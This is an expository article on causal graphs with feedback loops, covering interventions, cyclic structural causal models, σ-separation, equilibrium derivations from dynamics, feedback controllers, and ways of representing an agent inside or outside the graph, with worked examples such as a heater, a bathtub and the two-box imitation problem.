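# Causal graphs with feedback loops as models of an agent and its environment, and how to represent the agent inside the graph

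## Causal graphs, interventions, and the loop between an agent and its environment

A causal graph is a set of variables with an arrow from X to Y wherever Y depends directly on X. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what will happen if someone changes one of the variables, for example by giving a drug, raising a tax or moving an object. An agent, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a game-playing program, makes such changes. The environment also changes the agent, because what the agent does next depends on what it observes, which depends partly on what it did before. A graph that includes both the agent and its environment therefore contains a loop.

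In the standard theory, the agent is outside the graph and intervenes by setting a variable. But real agents are physical things in the world that the graph describes. Theorists have found several ways of representing agents in the graph, and these differ on what an agent's choice is.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build it from background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V, which the model explains; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

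Vᵢ ← fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ, the parents of Vᵢ, are the other variables in V that appear in its equation, and Uᵢ is its random noise. The graph follows from the equations: Vⱼ has an arrow to Vᵢ if Vⱼ appears in fᵢ.

The arrow in the formula marks an assignment, which runs one way only. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who gave the theory its present form, shows why this matters in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009), using a device with a multiplier, Y = 2X, and an adder, Z = Y + 1. To predict what happens if someone holds Y at 0, we replace Y = 2X with Y = 0 and solve, which gives Z = 1. We can also rearrange the two original equations algebraically so that neither belongs to a single component of the device. The rearranged equations have the same solutions as the originals, but neither is "the equation for Y", so we can't tell which one to replace. A causal model adds to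 the algebra the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which keeps working when someone tampers with another.

Pearl calls the deletion "surgery." The general term is "intervention," written do(X = x). An intervention replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Seeing that X = x and setting X to x can lead to different predictions. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, measured the difference in two agents, small programs they had trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has led to reward. Each agent had to walk through a T-shaped maze and pick up a pill at the end of one arm. The floor was either sand or grass. Agent A had trained only in mazes that had sand and a pill on the left, or grass and a pill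 on the right, while agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

Three variables describe a run: the floor F, the pill's place R, and the arm T where the agent ends up. Arrows run from F to T and from R to T, since either could steer the agent. A random choice by the experimenters ties the floor to the pill. Déletang and colleagues draw that choice as a hidden fourth variable, but because it settles the floor, F can stand in for it, with an arrow from F to R. (The shortcut is safe for questions about moving the pill. It would mislead anyone who asked about changing the floor, since a new floor does not move the pill.)

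Agent A learned to choose its direction by the floor, but to an onlooker it seems to have mastered the task, because it goes left with probability 0.996 when the pill is on the left. When the experimenters put the pill on the left themselves, written do(R = left), that probability is 0.536, close to chance. Agent B goes left with probability 0.996 in both cases. When the experimenters set the floor instead, the floor almost completely determines A's choice, while B's probability of going left stays near one half.

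The two predictions for A differ in a single term:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

If we see the pill on the left, we can infer that the floor is sand, so sand gets all the weight in the sum. We learn nothing about the floor by putting the pill there ourselves, so sand and grass each keep about half the weight. With the pill on the left, A almost always goes left on sand, so a figure of 0.536 implies that A goes left only about 8 per cent of the time on grass.

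Both formulas come from one rule about products. If a model has no cycles and its noise terms are independent of one another, its joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each factor giving the probability of that variable given its parents. For the maze this is P(f) · P(r | f) · P(t | f, r). The *truncated factorisation* gives the distribution after an intervention by striking out the factor of the variable that someone has set:

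P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every Vᵢ except X, with X = x wherever it appears.

In the maze, P(r | f) drops out, and summing what remains over the two floors gives the prediction for the moved pill. Every term on the right-hand side is an observational probability, which is why, according to Bareinboim and colleagues, passive data and the graph are enough to compute the effect of any intervention in such models. The rule fails if the graph omits a common cause of two of its variables, and it needs data on every combination that enters the sum. In the original mazes, grass never occurred with a pill on the left, so the experimenters had to move the pill to find out what A would do in that case.

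A *soft intervention* replaces the equation for X with another equation, which may still contain X's parents. In the product, this replaces the factor for X with a new one, whereas do(X = x) deletes it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, treats do(X = x) as the special case in which the new equation is constant. The new equation can also include a fresh random draw, as in the general definition used in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026).

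Soft interventions matter for agents because changing an agent's policy is a soft intervention. The policy is the rule by which the agent's observations determine its actions, and a causal model expresses that rule as equations. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example in which a mixture of an expert's policy and random moves replaces the expert's policy. The action still depends on the state of the world, but it depends less than before on the expert's unobserved intention.

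### The perception-action loop

In the maze example one variable, T, stood for everything the agent did. To bring out the loop one has to take the run apart moment by moment. Déletang and colleagues use four variables for each time step t: the state of the world Wₜ, the observation Oₜ, the agent's memory Mₜ and its action Aₜ. Their dependences are these:

- Wₜ depends on Wₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁
- Oₜ depends on Wₜ
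- Mₜ depends on Mₜ₋₁ and Oₜ
- Aₜ depends on Mₜ

The state of the world produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's memory, the memory produces an action, and the action and the current state together produce the next state. Each of these relationships becomes a structural equation when we add a random noise term.

This graph can be drawn with or without time subscripts. Without them it is a ring, world → observation → memory → action → world, and the world and memory each have an additional arrow to themselves. The graph is cyclic, meaning that following the arrows leads back to the start. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) has a diagram of this kind, a closed circuit in which a brain receives sensor signals from the world and sends signals to its actuators.

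With the subscripts, every variable has a copy for each time step and the arrows only run forward, from W₁ to O₁ to M₁ to A₁ to W₂ and so on. This is called a dynamic graph. It has no cycles, so the noise and the starting state fix every value, and the truncated factorisation applies if the noise terms are independent. A dynamic graph also shows when an intervention happens. For example, do(A₃ = a) overrides one action, and the agent's policy produces A₄ and all later actions as usual. The cyclic graph is far more compact, and may be the only one that can be drawn when the data don't record the separate steps. However, its equations must all hold at once, and they may have one solution, several or none.

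A graph of this kind can describe either the actual world or the agent's model of it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) uses different notation for each. Its perception-action graph describes the true dynamics of the single physical system containing both agent and environment, with probabilities written p, which the agent generally cannot access. The agent's own model of the world is internal to the agent and has separate probabilities, written q.

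The loop can also be modelled without separate nodes for observation and action. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) starts from a memory process and an environment process that influence each other directly. Two states of the environment then count as the same sensor value if they have the same influence on the next state of the memory, and a parallel construction gives the actions. Adding these nodes to the graph makes the interface explicit without changing the joint behaviour of memory and environment. The more substantive assumption is the earlier division of the variables into memory and environment. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) compares several published versions of the loop with its own and finds that they differ mainly in how they model the agent's dynamics.

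### The Cartesian boundary and the embedded agent

The Cartesian boundary is the assumed division between an agent and its environment, which only observations and actions cross. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain how this assumption helps and what happens without it.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and search for the presses that give the best result. He can hold in his head the whole game and every other game it might be. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is another fact about that world, and she will only ever take one action, so she has no function whose inputs she can vary. She is smaller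 than the world and cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

The theoretical model of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

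An embedded agent, like Emmy, is a physical part of the environment it acts on and reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such an agent, which they describe as entangled: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to those of the environment. The first property is the immediate problem for a causal graph, because the observation and action nodes of the perception-action loop are well-defined input and output channels. If a blow to the head can alter Emmy's memory, or if another machine runs a copy of her, those nodes leave out some of the connections between her and her environment.

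### Who intervenes

The do-operator describes what happens when something intervenes in a system. In the maze experiment, the analysts could intervene because they were outside the maze. Bareinboim and colleagues generalize this condition, requiring the change in X to come from outside the modelled system. They note that in many settings this just means that an agent outside the system acts on it deliberately. If the graph included everything, there would be no such agent. Pearl accepts this consequence, writing that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing separates the manipulator from the manipulated.

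Pearl does not think this should worry working scientists, who study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. Separating the piece from its background creates an outside from which to intervene and determines which way causation runs. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. If the piece under study contains the object, the motion of the hand changes the angle of a light ray, but if it contains the brain, the light ray moves the hand.

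Taxation, another of his examples, is closer to the difficulty of modeling agents. While economists gather their data, the government raises and lowers taxes in response to the economy, so the tax rate is a variable inside the loop. To predict what a new rate would do, they cut the link from the economy to the tax rate and treat the rate as set from outside the model, even though the same government sets it in both cases.

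That works well enough for an economist advising from a distance, but it is less help to Emmy, or to a government that wants to predict its own next decision along with everything else. Suppose somebody has a complete dynamic graph of Emmy's world. Her memory M₃ and the noise already determine her action A₃, so do(A₃ = a) describes a world in which the equation for A₃ no longer holds. This substitution is a mathematical operation, and no event in the graph corresponds to it. Emmy wants to know what would follow if she chose a with all her equations intact. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons about its own behaviour in this way can go wrong even when choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill.

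There are four main ways to represent the agent. The oldest is to leave the agent out and treat its action as an intervention on a graph of everything else. The second is to include the agent's policy in the graph as a mechanism that responds to other mechanisms. The series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green and would water less if he were given grass that needs less water. The third is to include the learning or natural selection that produced the policy, with arrows that run forward in time from the consequences of earlier behaviour to later behaviour. The fourth is to model a closed system with nobody outside it, in which the agent is a region that the pattern of arrows separates from the rest, as a skin or cell wall separates an organism from its surroundings.

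## What a feedback loop means in a causal graph

In a cyclic graph, every variable in a loop depends on the others in it, so we have to solve the equations together instead of computing the values one at a time by following the arrows. An intervention changes the equations, so it can also change how many solutions they have.

### A heater in cold weather

Consider an invented example. T is the number of degrees by which a room is warmer or colder than its owner wants. W is the deviation that the weather alone would cause, and H is the number of degrees that a heater adds. The heater adds four degrees for every degree by which the room is too cold, and it cools the room in the same proportion when it is too warm:

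T = W + H

H = −4T

The weather W and the heater H each have an arrow to T, and T has an arrow back to H. Substituting the second equation into the first gives T = W − 4T, so T = W/5 and H = −4W/5. If W = −10, the room is 2 degrees too cold and the heater is adding 8 degrees.

If someone switches the heater off, written do(H = 0), the second equation disappears and the first gives T = −10. Under do(H = 9), the room is 1 degree too cold. Each extra degree of heat makes the room one degree warmer.

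Someone who only recorded H and T over a winter would see the opposite pattern. They would record T = −1 and H = 4 on a day with W = −5, and T = −4 and H = 16 on a day with W = −20. The two are perfectly negatively correlated because the heater works hardest when the room is coldest. The weather disturbs only the first equation, so the recorded points all lie on the line of the second, H = −4T. One could recover the heater's rule from these points, but not the effect of heat on the room. If the weather had stayed the same while someone adjusted the heater's controls, the points would have fallen on the line T = W + H instead.

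### When the equations have a solution

The heater's equations have exactly one solution for any weather. Suppose an electrician wires the heater backwards and too weakly, so that H = T. The first equation becomes T = W + T, which every temperature satisfies if W = 0 and no temperature satisfies otherwise. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, illustrate the same two failures with a smaller model. The equations X₁ = X₂ and X₂ = X₁ hold whenever both variables have the same value, and changing the first to X₁ = X₂ + 1 leaves no solution.

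Nonlinear loops can have more than one solution. If X₁ = X₂ − X₂² + E² and X₂ = X₁, where E is noise, then X₁ and X₂ are either both E or both −E. The equations and the noise do not fix a probability distribution over X₁ and X₂, because nothing in the model determines which solution occurs. None of this can happen in an acyclic model, where we start with the variables that have no parents and compute each of the others from its parents.

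An intervention can also destroy a solution that existed before it. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give this example, in which the noise terms E are independent and normally distributed:

X₁ = X₂ + E₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + E₂

X₃ = −X₁ + E₃

Without intervention, the model has one solution, in which X₂ = E₂ + E₃ and the values of X₁ and X₃ follow from X₂. The loop between X₁ and X₂ would grow without limit on its own, since each passes the other's value back in full, but X₁ also affects X₂ through X₃ with the opposite sign, which cancels its direct effect. Setting X₃ to 1 removes this cancellation. The first two equations then require E₁ + E₂ = −1, which has probability zero, so the model has no solution. Setting X₂ to 1 as well cuts the remaining loop, and the model has a solution again.

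To exclude such cases, the 2021 paper requires every part of the model to have a unique solution. A model is *uniquely solvable* with respect to a set of its variables if, for almost every value of the noise, the equations for that set have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. A model is *simple* if this holds for every set of its variables. An intervention deletes the equations of some variables. In a simple model the remaining equations always have one solution, so every intervention leads to exactly one distribution, and the resulting model is also simple. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the heater model, because we can solve for T given H, for H given T, and for both given W. The three-variable model is not simple because X₁ and X₂ do not have a unique solution given X₃.

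Simplicity also preserves the ordinary meaning of an arrow, because in a simple model one variable can affect another only along a chain of arrows. Bongers and colleagues construct a four-variable model that is not simple, in which changing X₁ changes X₄ although no chain of arrows leads from X₁ to X₄. X₃ depends only on itself, through the equation X₃ = X₃, which every value satisfies, and X₄ equals X₃. The equation for X₂ has a solution only if X₁ and X₃ are equal. When X₁ changes, X₃ must therefore take the same value for the model to have a solution, and X₄ changes too.

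However, simple models leave out systems with more than one resting state, such as a switch that can stay on or off. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) extends the theory to models without unique solutions, for which earlier frameworks did not define a probability distribution.

### Reading independence from a graph with a loop

Statisticians also use causal graphs to work out which variables are independent. X and Y are independent given a set of variables C if, once C is known, learning X gives no further information about Y. In acyclic models the test for this is *d-separation*. A variable on a path between X and Y is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. C blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no descendants in C. If C blocks every path between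 X and Y, they are d-separated given C, which implies that they are independent given C.

The test can fail when the graph has a loop. Bongers and colleagues use four equations with independent, standard normal noise:

X₁ = E₁

X₂ = E₂

X₃ = X₁X₄ + E₃

X₄ = X₂X₃ + E₄

X₃ and X₄ form a loop, which X₁ enters at X₃ and X₂ enters at X₄. Every path from X₁ to X₂ has X₃ or X₄ on it as a non-collider, so knowing both should make X₁ and X₂ independent. It does not, and the joint density shows why. Writing φ for the standard normal density, we get

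p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = φ(x₁) · φ(x₂) · φ(x₃ − x₁x₄) · φ(x₄ − x₂x₃) · |1 − x₁x₂|

The first four factors are the densities of the four noise terms. The last factor accounts for how solving the two loop equations together stretches or squeezes the space of noise values. Once x₃ and x₄ are known, each of the first four factors contains at most one of x₁ and x₂. The last contains both and cannot be written as a function of x₁ times a function of x₂, so X₁ and X₂ are still dependent given X₃ and X₄.

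*σ-separation*, which Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij introduced in 2017, changes the test's rule for non-colliders. Two variables belong to the same strongly connected component if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other variables. A non-collider in C now blocks a path only if it has an arrow along that path to a variable in a different component. *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) calls such non-colliders "blockable". In the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, the arrow out of X₃ leads to X₄, which is in the same component, so X₃ no longer blocks the path. X₄ is a collider in C, so it does not block the path either. X₁ and X₂ are therefore not σ-separated, which agrees with the density.

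Another way to reach the same answer is to remove the loop. We solve the equations for X₃ and X₄ together and write each in terms of X₁, X₂ and the noise:

X₃ = (X₁E₄ + E₃) / (1 − X₁X₂)

X₄ = (X₂E₃ + E₄) / (1 − X₁X₂)

The new graph has no cycle, and both X₁ and X₂ have arrows to X₃ and X₄. Ordinary d-separation applies and shows that X₁ and X₂ are dependent given their common effects. The new model produces the same observations as the old one but different results under intervention. Setting X₃ changes X₄ in the original but not in the new model, where X₃ has no arrow to anything.

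σ-separation applies to every simple model, but it yields fewer independences than d-separation. The stronger test remains valid for some cyclic models. In a linear model the stretching factor is a constant, so it creates no dependence, provided that the noise is well enough behaved. For discrete variables Judea Pearl and Rina Dechter published a proof in 1996, to which Radford Neal found a counterexample in 2000. Bongers and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition of unique solvability. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) likewise confines d-separation to acyclic, discrete and linear models, and uses σ-separation for the rest.

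In the agent-environment loop world → observation → memory → action → world, the observation and the action d-separate the memory from the world. They do not σ-separate them, because the whole ring is one strongly connected component. σ-separation therefore does not establish that the observation and the action screen off the inside of the agent from everything outside it. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction in cyclic models, where variables that are not adjacent to the target can still carry information about it through feedback.

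### Putting the loop back in time

A cyclic model contains no times, although the heater obviously takes time to warm a room. One way to supply them is to treat the equations as rules for updating the values from one moment to the next. Suppose that the heater reacts to the current temperature and the room takes on the full effect by the next moment. Writing T' for the next temperature, we have

T' = W − 4T

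With W = −10 and a start at T = 0, the temperature deviation goes 0, −10, 30, −130. T = −2 is still a solution, because a room at exactly −2 would stay there. But each step multiplies the distance from −2 by four and reverses its direction, so a room that starts anywhere else swings further and further from −2.

Now suppose that the room responds more slowly and covers only a tenth of the gap in each step:

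T' = T + 0.1(W − 5T)

The deviation goes 0, −1, −1.5, −1.75 and on towards −2, halving the remaining distance at each step. Both rules have the same static equations, T = W + H and H = −4T, so they have the same cyclic graph and the same equilibrium. But only one of the rooms converges to that equilibrium. We can calculate the equilibrium from the static model, but we need to know the dynamics to find out whether the system settles there.

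If someone switches the heater off, both rooms again settle at the same temperature, −10. The fast room gets there in one step and stays, while the slow room covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. For the fast room, the static model is therefore right about the effect of do(H = 0) but wrong about what happens when nobody intervenes.

### How equilibrium models come from differential equations

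Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, worked out when a static causal model correctly describes a process in continuous time. They begin with a differential equation for each variable, which gives its rate of change as a function of its parents. A version for the heater would be

dT/dt = W + H − T

dH/dt = −4T − H

At equilibrium both rates are zero. Setting them to zero and solving the first equation for T and the second for H gives back the heater's two structural equations.

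Once both left-hand sides are zero, the algebra doesn't show which equation governs the room and which governs the heater, the same problem as with Pearl's multiplier and adder. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it describes.

An intervention in the differential equations can be modeled as a force that pushes a variable towards a target value, in the limit where the force becomes infinitely strong. The variable then starts at the target and stays there, just as it would if its rate of change were replaced with zero and its starting value were set to the target.

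We can now predict the effect of an intervention in two ways. We can intervene on the process and wait for it to settle, or we can first derive the static model and then intervene on that. The main theorem of Mooij and colleagues gives two conditions under which the predictions agree. First, the system must settle to the same equilibrium from any starting point, both before and after the intervention. Second, for each variable, if we hold fixed all the other variables it depends on, and perhaps some more, the variables left free must also settle to a single equilibrium. This second condition lets us write each variable's equilibrium value as a function of its parents.

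The heater satisfies both conditions, and so does a row of weights joined by springs between two walls, as long as there is friction. If someone pulls one weight aside and holds it, the others swing for a while and then come to rest at new positions. If the springs are identical, the equation for each free weight puts it halfway between its neighbours. The graph therefore has a two-way loop between each pair of neighbouring free weights, which represents their effect on each other through the spring.

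The classic Lotka–Volterra model of rabbits and wolves does not satisfy the first condition. The equations have an equilibrium at which both species survive, but the populations circle around it forever unless they start exactly there. A static model built from that equilibrium would describe a state that the populations never settle into. If the number of wolves is held fixed at a high enough level, the rabbits die out and the system does settle.

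Even when the conditions hold, the static model loses information. Mooij and colleagues note that it omits the speed of convergence and that different dynamics can lead to the same structural equations. They leave out random noise for simplicity. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) derives static models from noisy processes, also under stability assumptions, and describes these models as compressed representations of what happens over time. The question of stability also arises for the equilibria that learning processes reach.

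### When the order of intervening and settling matters

A bathtub shows what can go wrong when the second condition fails. Water flows in at rate Q_in and out through a drain of size K at rate Q_out. The depth D determines the pressure P at the drain, and P and K together determine Q_out. If Q_in exceeds Q_out, the water rises until the two rates match.

Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, takes the example from the computer scientist Yumi Iwasaki and the economist Herbert Simon. Simon had a method for finding causal order, in which the causes of a variable are those we must solve for first. In the bathtub at equilibrium, the outflow has to equal the inflow, so Q_in alone fixes Q_out. Given Q_out and K, we can solve for the pressure, and given the pressure we can solve for the depth. The arrows run

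Q_in → Q_out → P → D

with another arrow from K to P. In the short run the arrows among the last three go the other way, from depth to pressure to outflow.

The equilibrium graph gives the right answer for some interventions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pressure P equals depth, Q_out = K · P, the inflow is 10, and the drain size K is 1. The depth settles at 10. If a plumber widens the drain to K = 2, the outflow jumps at first, then returns to 10 as the depth falls to 5. So K changes the depth but has no lasting effect on the outflow, as the graph implies.

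The equilibrium graph gives the wrong result for setting the depth, D. Suppose someone keeps the water at 20 by pouring in or scooping out whatever is needed. D has no outgoing arrows in the equilibrium graph, so setting it should leave the outflow at 10. In the actual tub, the pressure is 20 and so is the outflow. To get the right answer, we have to intervene first and then let the system settle.

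Mooij and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because the depth does not appear in the equation for its own rate of change, dD/dt = Q_in − Q_out. If we hold the two flows fixed at different values, the water rises or falls without end. In the heater, the −T term in the first differential equation prevents this. The computer scientist Denver Dash drew attention to the problem in the 2000s. Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij argued in 2019 that structural causal models cannot represent the causal behaviour of every system at equilibrium, and proposed a more general kind of model.

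The seriousness of the problem depends partly on the choice of variables. If we substitute pressure and outflow into the equation for the depth, we get dD/dt = Q_in − K · D, which does contain D, and the depth settles. The problem came from treating the outflow as a separate variable that someone could hold fixed while the depth kept changing.

### What a governor keeps constant

Loops like the heater's occur throughout biology and engineering, and philosophers disagree about what they do. The standard example is the centrifugal governor that James Watt used on steam engines. A spindle turned by the engine carries two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Textbooks often describe the governor as keeping the engine's speed constant under changing loads, and explain homeostasis,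 such as the regulation of body temperature, in the same way.

Weinberger argues that this description is mistaken. The textbooks' own equations imply that the engine's speed depends on the load, though only weakly. The governor matches the supply of steam to the engine's work, and it needs the variation in speed to do so. If an outside intervention held the speed fixed, the balls would stay where they were, and the valve would no longer respond when a factory connected another loom. On this view, it is a mistake to equate control with intervention, since setting the controlled variable would stop the controller from working.

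The heater has the same structure. Its temperature deviation is W/5, so when the weather gets colder, the room cools by a fifth as much. The heat is −4W/5, so it follows the weather closely. If someone fixes T at zero by other means, the heater switches off and no longer responds to the weather.

Weinberger accepts that the governor keeps speed within a limited range, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. His argument also applies less well to some controllers. Suppose the heater keeps raising its output for as long as the room is too cold, instead of setting its output according to the temperature: dH/dt = −T. The system can be at equilibrium only when T = 0, so the room settles at exactly the desired temperature in any weather, with the heat at −W. This controller holds its variable constant in the long run, although the temperature still has to move for a while after each change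 in the weather.

Such a controller also produces a failure like the bathtub's. Fixing the temperature at −1 would make the heat increase forever, because H is missing from the equation for its own rate of change. Data from the system at rest would not show the heater's effect, since the temperature deviation is always zero while the heat varies. An observer could easily conclude that heater and temperature are unrelated.

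The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that cognition might not be computation. An engineer who thought in terms of computation would build one part to measure the engine's speed and another to adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such division, and van Gelder denied that it contains any representation of the speed. The shape of the loop does not settle whether such a regulator counts as an agent.

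### Counterfactuals and changes of policy

A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. On a day when T = −2 and H = 8, what would the temperature have been if the heater had responded half as strongly? We work out the weather from what we saw, W = T − H = −10. Keeping that weather, we replace the heater's equation with H = −2T and solve again to get T = −3⅓. A *twin model* represents both cases together, using one copy of the variables for the actual case and another for the imagined case, with the same noise in both.

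This change to the heater is a soft intervention, since the heater still responds to the temperature. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, study a family of such changes. They replace the equation Xᵢ = fᵢ with

Xᵢ = a · fᵢ + b

where a rescales the variable's normal response and b shifts it. Setting a to zero gives the ordinary intervention do(Xᵢ = b).

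They guarantee that the twin model still has exactly one solution after such a change by requiring the original equations to be a *contraction*. This means that if we feed two different sets of values into the right-hand sides, with the same noise, the distance between the results is at most κ times the distance between the inputs, for some fixed κ less than 1. Repeatedly applying a contraction brings any starting values to the same point, so the model has one solution. The same is true of any subset of the equations, so every contraction model is simple, and the diverging behaviour of the fast room cannot occur in one.

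Saha and colleagues then prove that the twin model remains simple after any shift-scale intervention in which a lies between −1 and 1. The shift b can be any size, because adding the same b to two results leaves the distance between them unchanged. Multiplying both results by a cannot increase that distance. The theorem also covers several such interventions in a row, since the product of their scale factors also lies between −1 and 1.

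The limit on a excludes some of the questions that motivate the work, such as what would happen if everyone received 20 per cent more of a drug (a = 1.2). The same proof would work for this case if 1.2κ were less than 1, so the limit is stricter than necessary for models that contract strongly.

The contraction requirement is harder to relax, as the heater shows. The heater model is simple, so it still has a solution after any ordinary intervention, but it is not a contraction, because the heater multiplies differences in temperature by four. Rescaling the heater's response by a = −¼, which is well within the limit, changes its equation to H = T. This is the backwards heater, whose equations have no solution unless W is zero. An agent in a loop can therefore leave a model without a solution by changing its policy, even if every fixed action would have a definite result.

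## The agent as an intervention made from outside the graph

Control theory and reinforcement learning leave the agent out of the graph. They model its actions as do-operations on the environment and its policy as a soft intervention that supplies an equation for the action node. An agent that carelessly abandons this method makes a specific and serious mistake, even though the method looks naive for Emmy's situation.

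### Dividing a history between agent and environment

Suppose that an agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action a₁, the environment returns an observation o₁, the agent chooses a₂, and so on for T rounds. If h stands for everything that happened before the current action, the probability of a whole history is

P(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | h) · μ(oₜ | h, aₜ)

The π terms are the agent's policy and the μ terms describe the environment. Any joint distribution over a sequence can be written as such a product, so the split itself requires no causal assumption. The causal assumption is that the two kinds of term belong to separate mechanisms, so the policy could be replaced without changing any μ term. We can then predict the result of do(aₜ = a) by deleting the π term for aₜ, or predict what a different agent would experience in the same environment by replacing all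 the π terms.

Now suppose that the agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a set of candidates μ_θ, one for each value of an unknown θ, and gives each a prior probability w(θ). After a history, Bayes' rule makes the probability of θ proportional to

w(θ) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | h) · μ_θ(oₜ | h, aₜ)

The policy can respond only to what the agent has seen, so the π terms are the same for every candidate and cancel when we divide by the total:

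w(θ | history) ∝ w(θ) · ∏ₜ μ_θ(oₜ | h, aₜ)

The agent learns from how the environment responded to its actions, not from the fact that it took them. A gambler who has pulled the lever of one slot machine a hundred times knows how often it paid out, but the fact that she chose it a hundred times is not further evidence that it is a good machine.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

The π terms no longer cancel if the agent's model of the actions comes from someone who knew more than the agent. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A program trained on records of her choices and their results learns to predict both, although the records do not include what she knew.

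As long as the expert opens the boxes, the program predicts well. Before she moves, it gives each box probability ½. Once she opens the left one, it can work out where the prize is:

P(prize left | expert opens left) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

Then the program has to open a box itself. It samples an action from its prediction of what the expert would do, which gives each box a probability of one half, and gets "left". If it adds this action to its history like any other event, the same calculation assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left. If it had sampled "right", it would have assigned probability 1 to the right. Half the time it will find a frog, an event to which it gave probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined for such an event.

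The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention. In the graph, an arrow runs from the prize's location to the expert's choice, and do(open left) removes it:

P(prize left | do(open left)) = P(prize left) = ½

The program should therefore expect a prize with probability ½. Opening the box is still informative, because a frog on the left means the prize is on the right.

The mistake is to use the expert's equation for an action she did not produce. Her policy depends on the location of the prize, so it does not cancel from Bayes' rule. The program's policy is a coin toss, which does not depend on the location. If we make a soft intervention that replaces the expert's policy with the coin toss, ordinary conditioning also gives ½.

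The records are misleading about the environment too. Every box the expert opened contained the prize, so the recorded probability of a prize given "open left" is 1, but this holds only when the person choosing knows where the prize is. We can estimate the μ terms from a recorded history only if nothing hidden influences both the actions and the observations.

Repetition makes the error worse. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program imitates her for twenty rounds without being told which machine is best. If it counts its own choices as evidence, picking machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those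 odds by only three, so they double even when the machine doesn't pay out.

This program settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. In one of those two, it chose machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. When the program treated its choices as interventions, only the wins and losses counted as evidence, and by the end of all three runs it was choosing the best machine most of the time. This corrected procedure is *Thompson sampling*, a well-known method in which the agent draws a guess about θ from its current probabilities and acts as if the guess were true.

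The error does little harm when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If the program can see the prize, it makes the same prediction whether it treats the action as something it observed or something it set. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous. Ortega and colleagues were concerned with language models, whose own earlier sentences enter their history alongside the user's. They imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers after the customer has told it the menu is tacos.

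To use do() correctly, the program also needs a graph whose arrows point the right way. If someone waited to see which box the program chose and then put the prize there, choosing the left box would cause the prize to be on the left. The same calculation would then give a probability of 1 that the prize is on the left, given do(open left). Records of choices and results can't distinguish this case from the original one.

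### Decision nodes without equations

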